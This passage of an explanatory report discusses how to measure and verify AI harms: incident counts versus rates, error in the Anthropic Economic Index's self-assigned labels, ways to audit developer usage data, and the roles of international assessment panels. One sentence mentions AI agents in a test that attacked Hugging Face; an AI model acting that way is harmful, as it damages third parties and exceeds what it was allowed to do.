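| Harmful events | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful events per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Share that reach the press | 10% | 20% |
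| Entries in the database | 20 | 80 |

The database shows four times as many incidents, but the real number has only doubled, and the risk per task has halved. A newspaper could truthfully report a large rise in AI harm while a developer truthfully announced that its products were twice as safe.

The right measure depends on the question. A hospital that treats the victims needs to know the total, while the rate matters more to someone deciding whether to use the product. A regulator probably needs both. But the public database provides only the last row, and developers hold the first row, which is needed to calculate a rate.

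### What developers publish about their own products

Some developers release part of that information. The best-known example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which reports the kinds of work people do with Claude, Anthropic's model, and estimates whether they hand a task over entirely or work on it with Claude.

Outside researchers already depend on AI developers' usage data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use Claude to assist them. The team calls the age pattern its most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, because interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce it.

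That evidence rests on labels that Claude assigned to its own conversations. Suppose 40% of conversations really involve automation. If Claude recognises 90% of those and mislabels 20% of the rest as automation, the published share will be

(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 48%

If a new version of Claude mislabels only 10% of the rest, the share drops to 42%. People would appear to be handing over less of their work, even though their behaviour had not changed.

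The set of conversations can also change between editions. The March 2025 edition of the Index covered only Anthropic's consumer app, while later ones added businesses that build Claude into their own software. The link between automation and falling youth employment held in both the earlier and later data, but the results for assistance were less clear in the later data. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) had a similar limit, because it covered consumer accounts but not business plans. Neither the Index nor this paper should be treated as a survey of how the economy uses AI.

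To check the labels, an outsider could draw a random sample of conversations, have people classify them and compare the results with Claude's. METR's team inside Anthropic is well placed to do this, except that its terms let Anthropic withhold customer data. That exception protects users, who never agreed to let METR read their conversations. There are a few ways around it:

- Outsiders could write 1,000 conversations whose purpose they know and ask Anthropic to run its classifier on them. This would measure its errors without exposing anyone, though invented conversations may be easier to classify than real ones.
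- Users could volunteer their own conversations, but volunteers may not be typical.
- An approved program could count the real logs inside a sealed computing environment and release only the totals, much as a verifier could test a model there without seeing its weights.

None of these would reveal conversations that the developer had left out of the logs. To detect such omissions, an auditor could compare the number of logged conversations with billing records, or with the amount of computing Anthropic's chips did for customers. Surveys of employers would be a rougher check, but they don't depend on the developer. According to Infobae, the economist Anders Humlum told NPR that the firms spending most on AI subscriptions are also the ones hiring most. Usage data should be read alongside outside evidence of this sort, although Humlum's observation doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since a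 growing firm buys more of everything.

Usage data also does not show what developers do with their models internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so they would not have appeared in any report on how customers use OpenAI's products.

### Who puts the evidence together

Two international bodies assess AI's wider effects. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI safety summit, which the UK hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026. It reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can manage them, but it doesn't recommend particular policies.

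The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members don't represent their governments. They produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for a UN meeting on AI governance. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and excluded military uses of AI from the panel's scope.

Neither body has a mandate to check compliance. They can't demand a developer's logs, inspect a data centre or declare that a government has broken a promise. Both mainly review existing research, so if that research relies on what developers choose to publish, their reviews will too.

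They could still help verifiers, as the scientists who noticed the unexplained CFC-11 emissions did, but those scientists had decades of consistent measurements. The UN panel may help verification most by persuading countries to count incidents and survey employers in the same way. Countries that reject the panel's political conclusions might still accept a common reporting form.

### From a trend to a broken rule

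Social data can reveal harm that no commitment covers. None of the major pledges on frontier AI promises to protect entry-level jobs, so a verifier could check every pledge without noticing that young people were finding fewer openings.

Measuring AI's effects can also show that a rule targets the wrong thing. Suppose a state responded to the Stanford findings by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice before replacing anyone with AI. Junior employment could keep falling even if every employer complied, because firms are mostly leaving posts unfilled rather than dismissing people. An inspector who checked only the notices would find full compliance and would need payroll data to see that the rule had not stopped the decline.

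Tracing a trend back to a particular developer is much harder. A bank that hires fewer analysts may use Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, or it may have cut its graduate scheme because a rival did. ADP's records are anonymous, so the Stanford team can't tell which firms adopted AI. An incident database is more helpful because its entries often name the company whose product was allegedly involved. But to decide whether that company broke a commitment, someone still has to compare the commitment with the company's internal records.

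These measures are weakest on the rare disasters that many frontier AI commitments are meant to prevent. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. If the annual chance is 0.1%, that rises to 99%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very little help in telling which risk people had faced, even though one is ten times the other. Near misses are more common and so more informative, but many happen inside developers, where public databases are least likely to include them.
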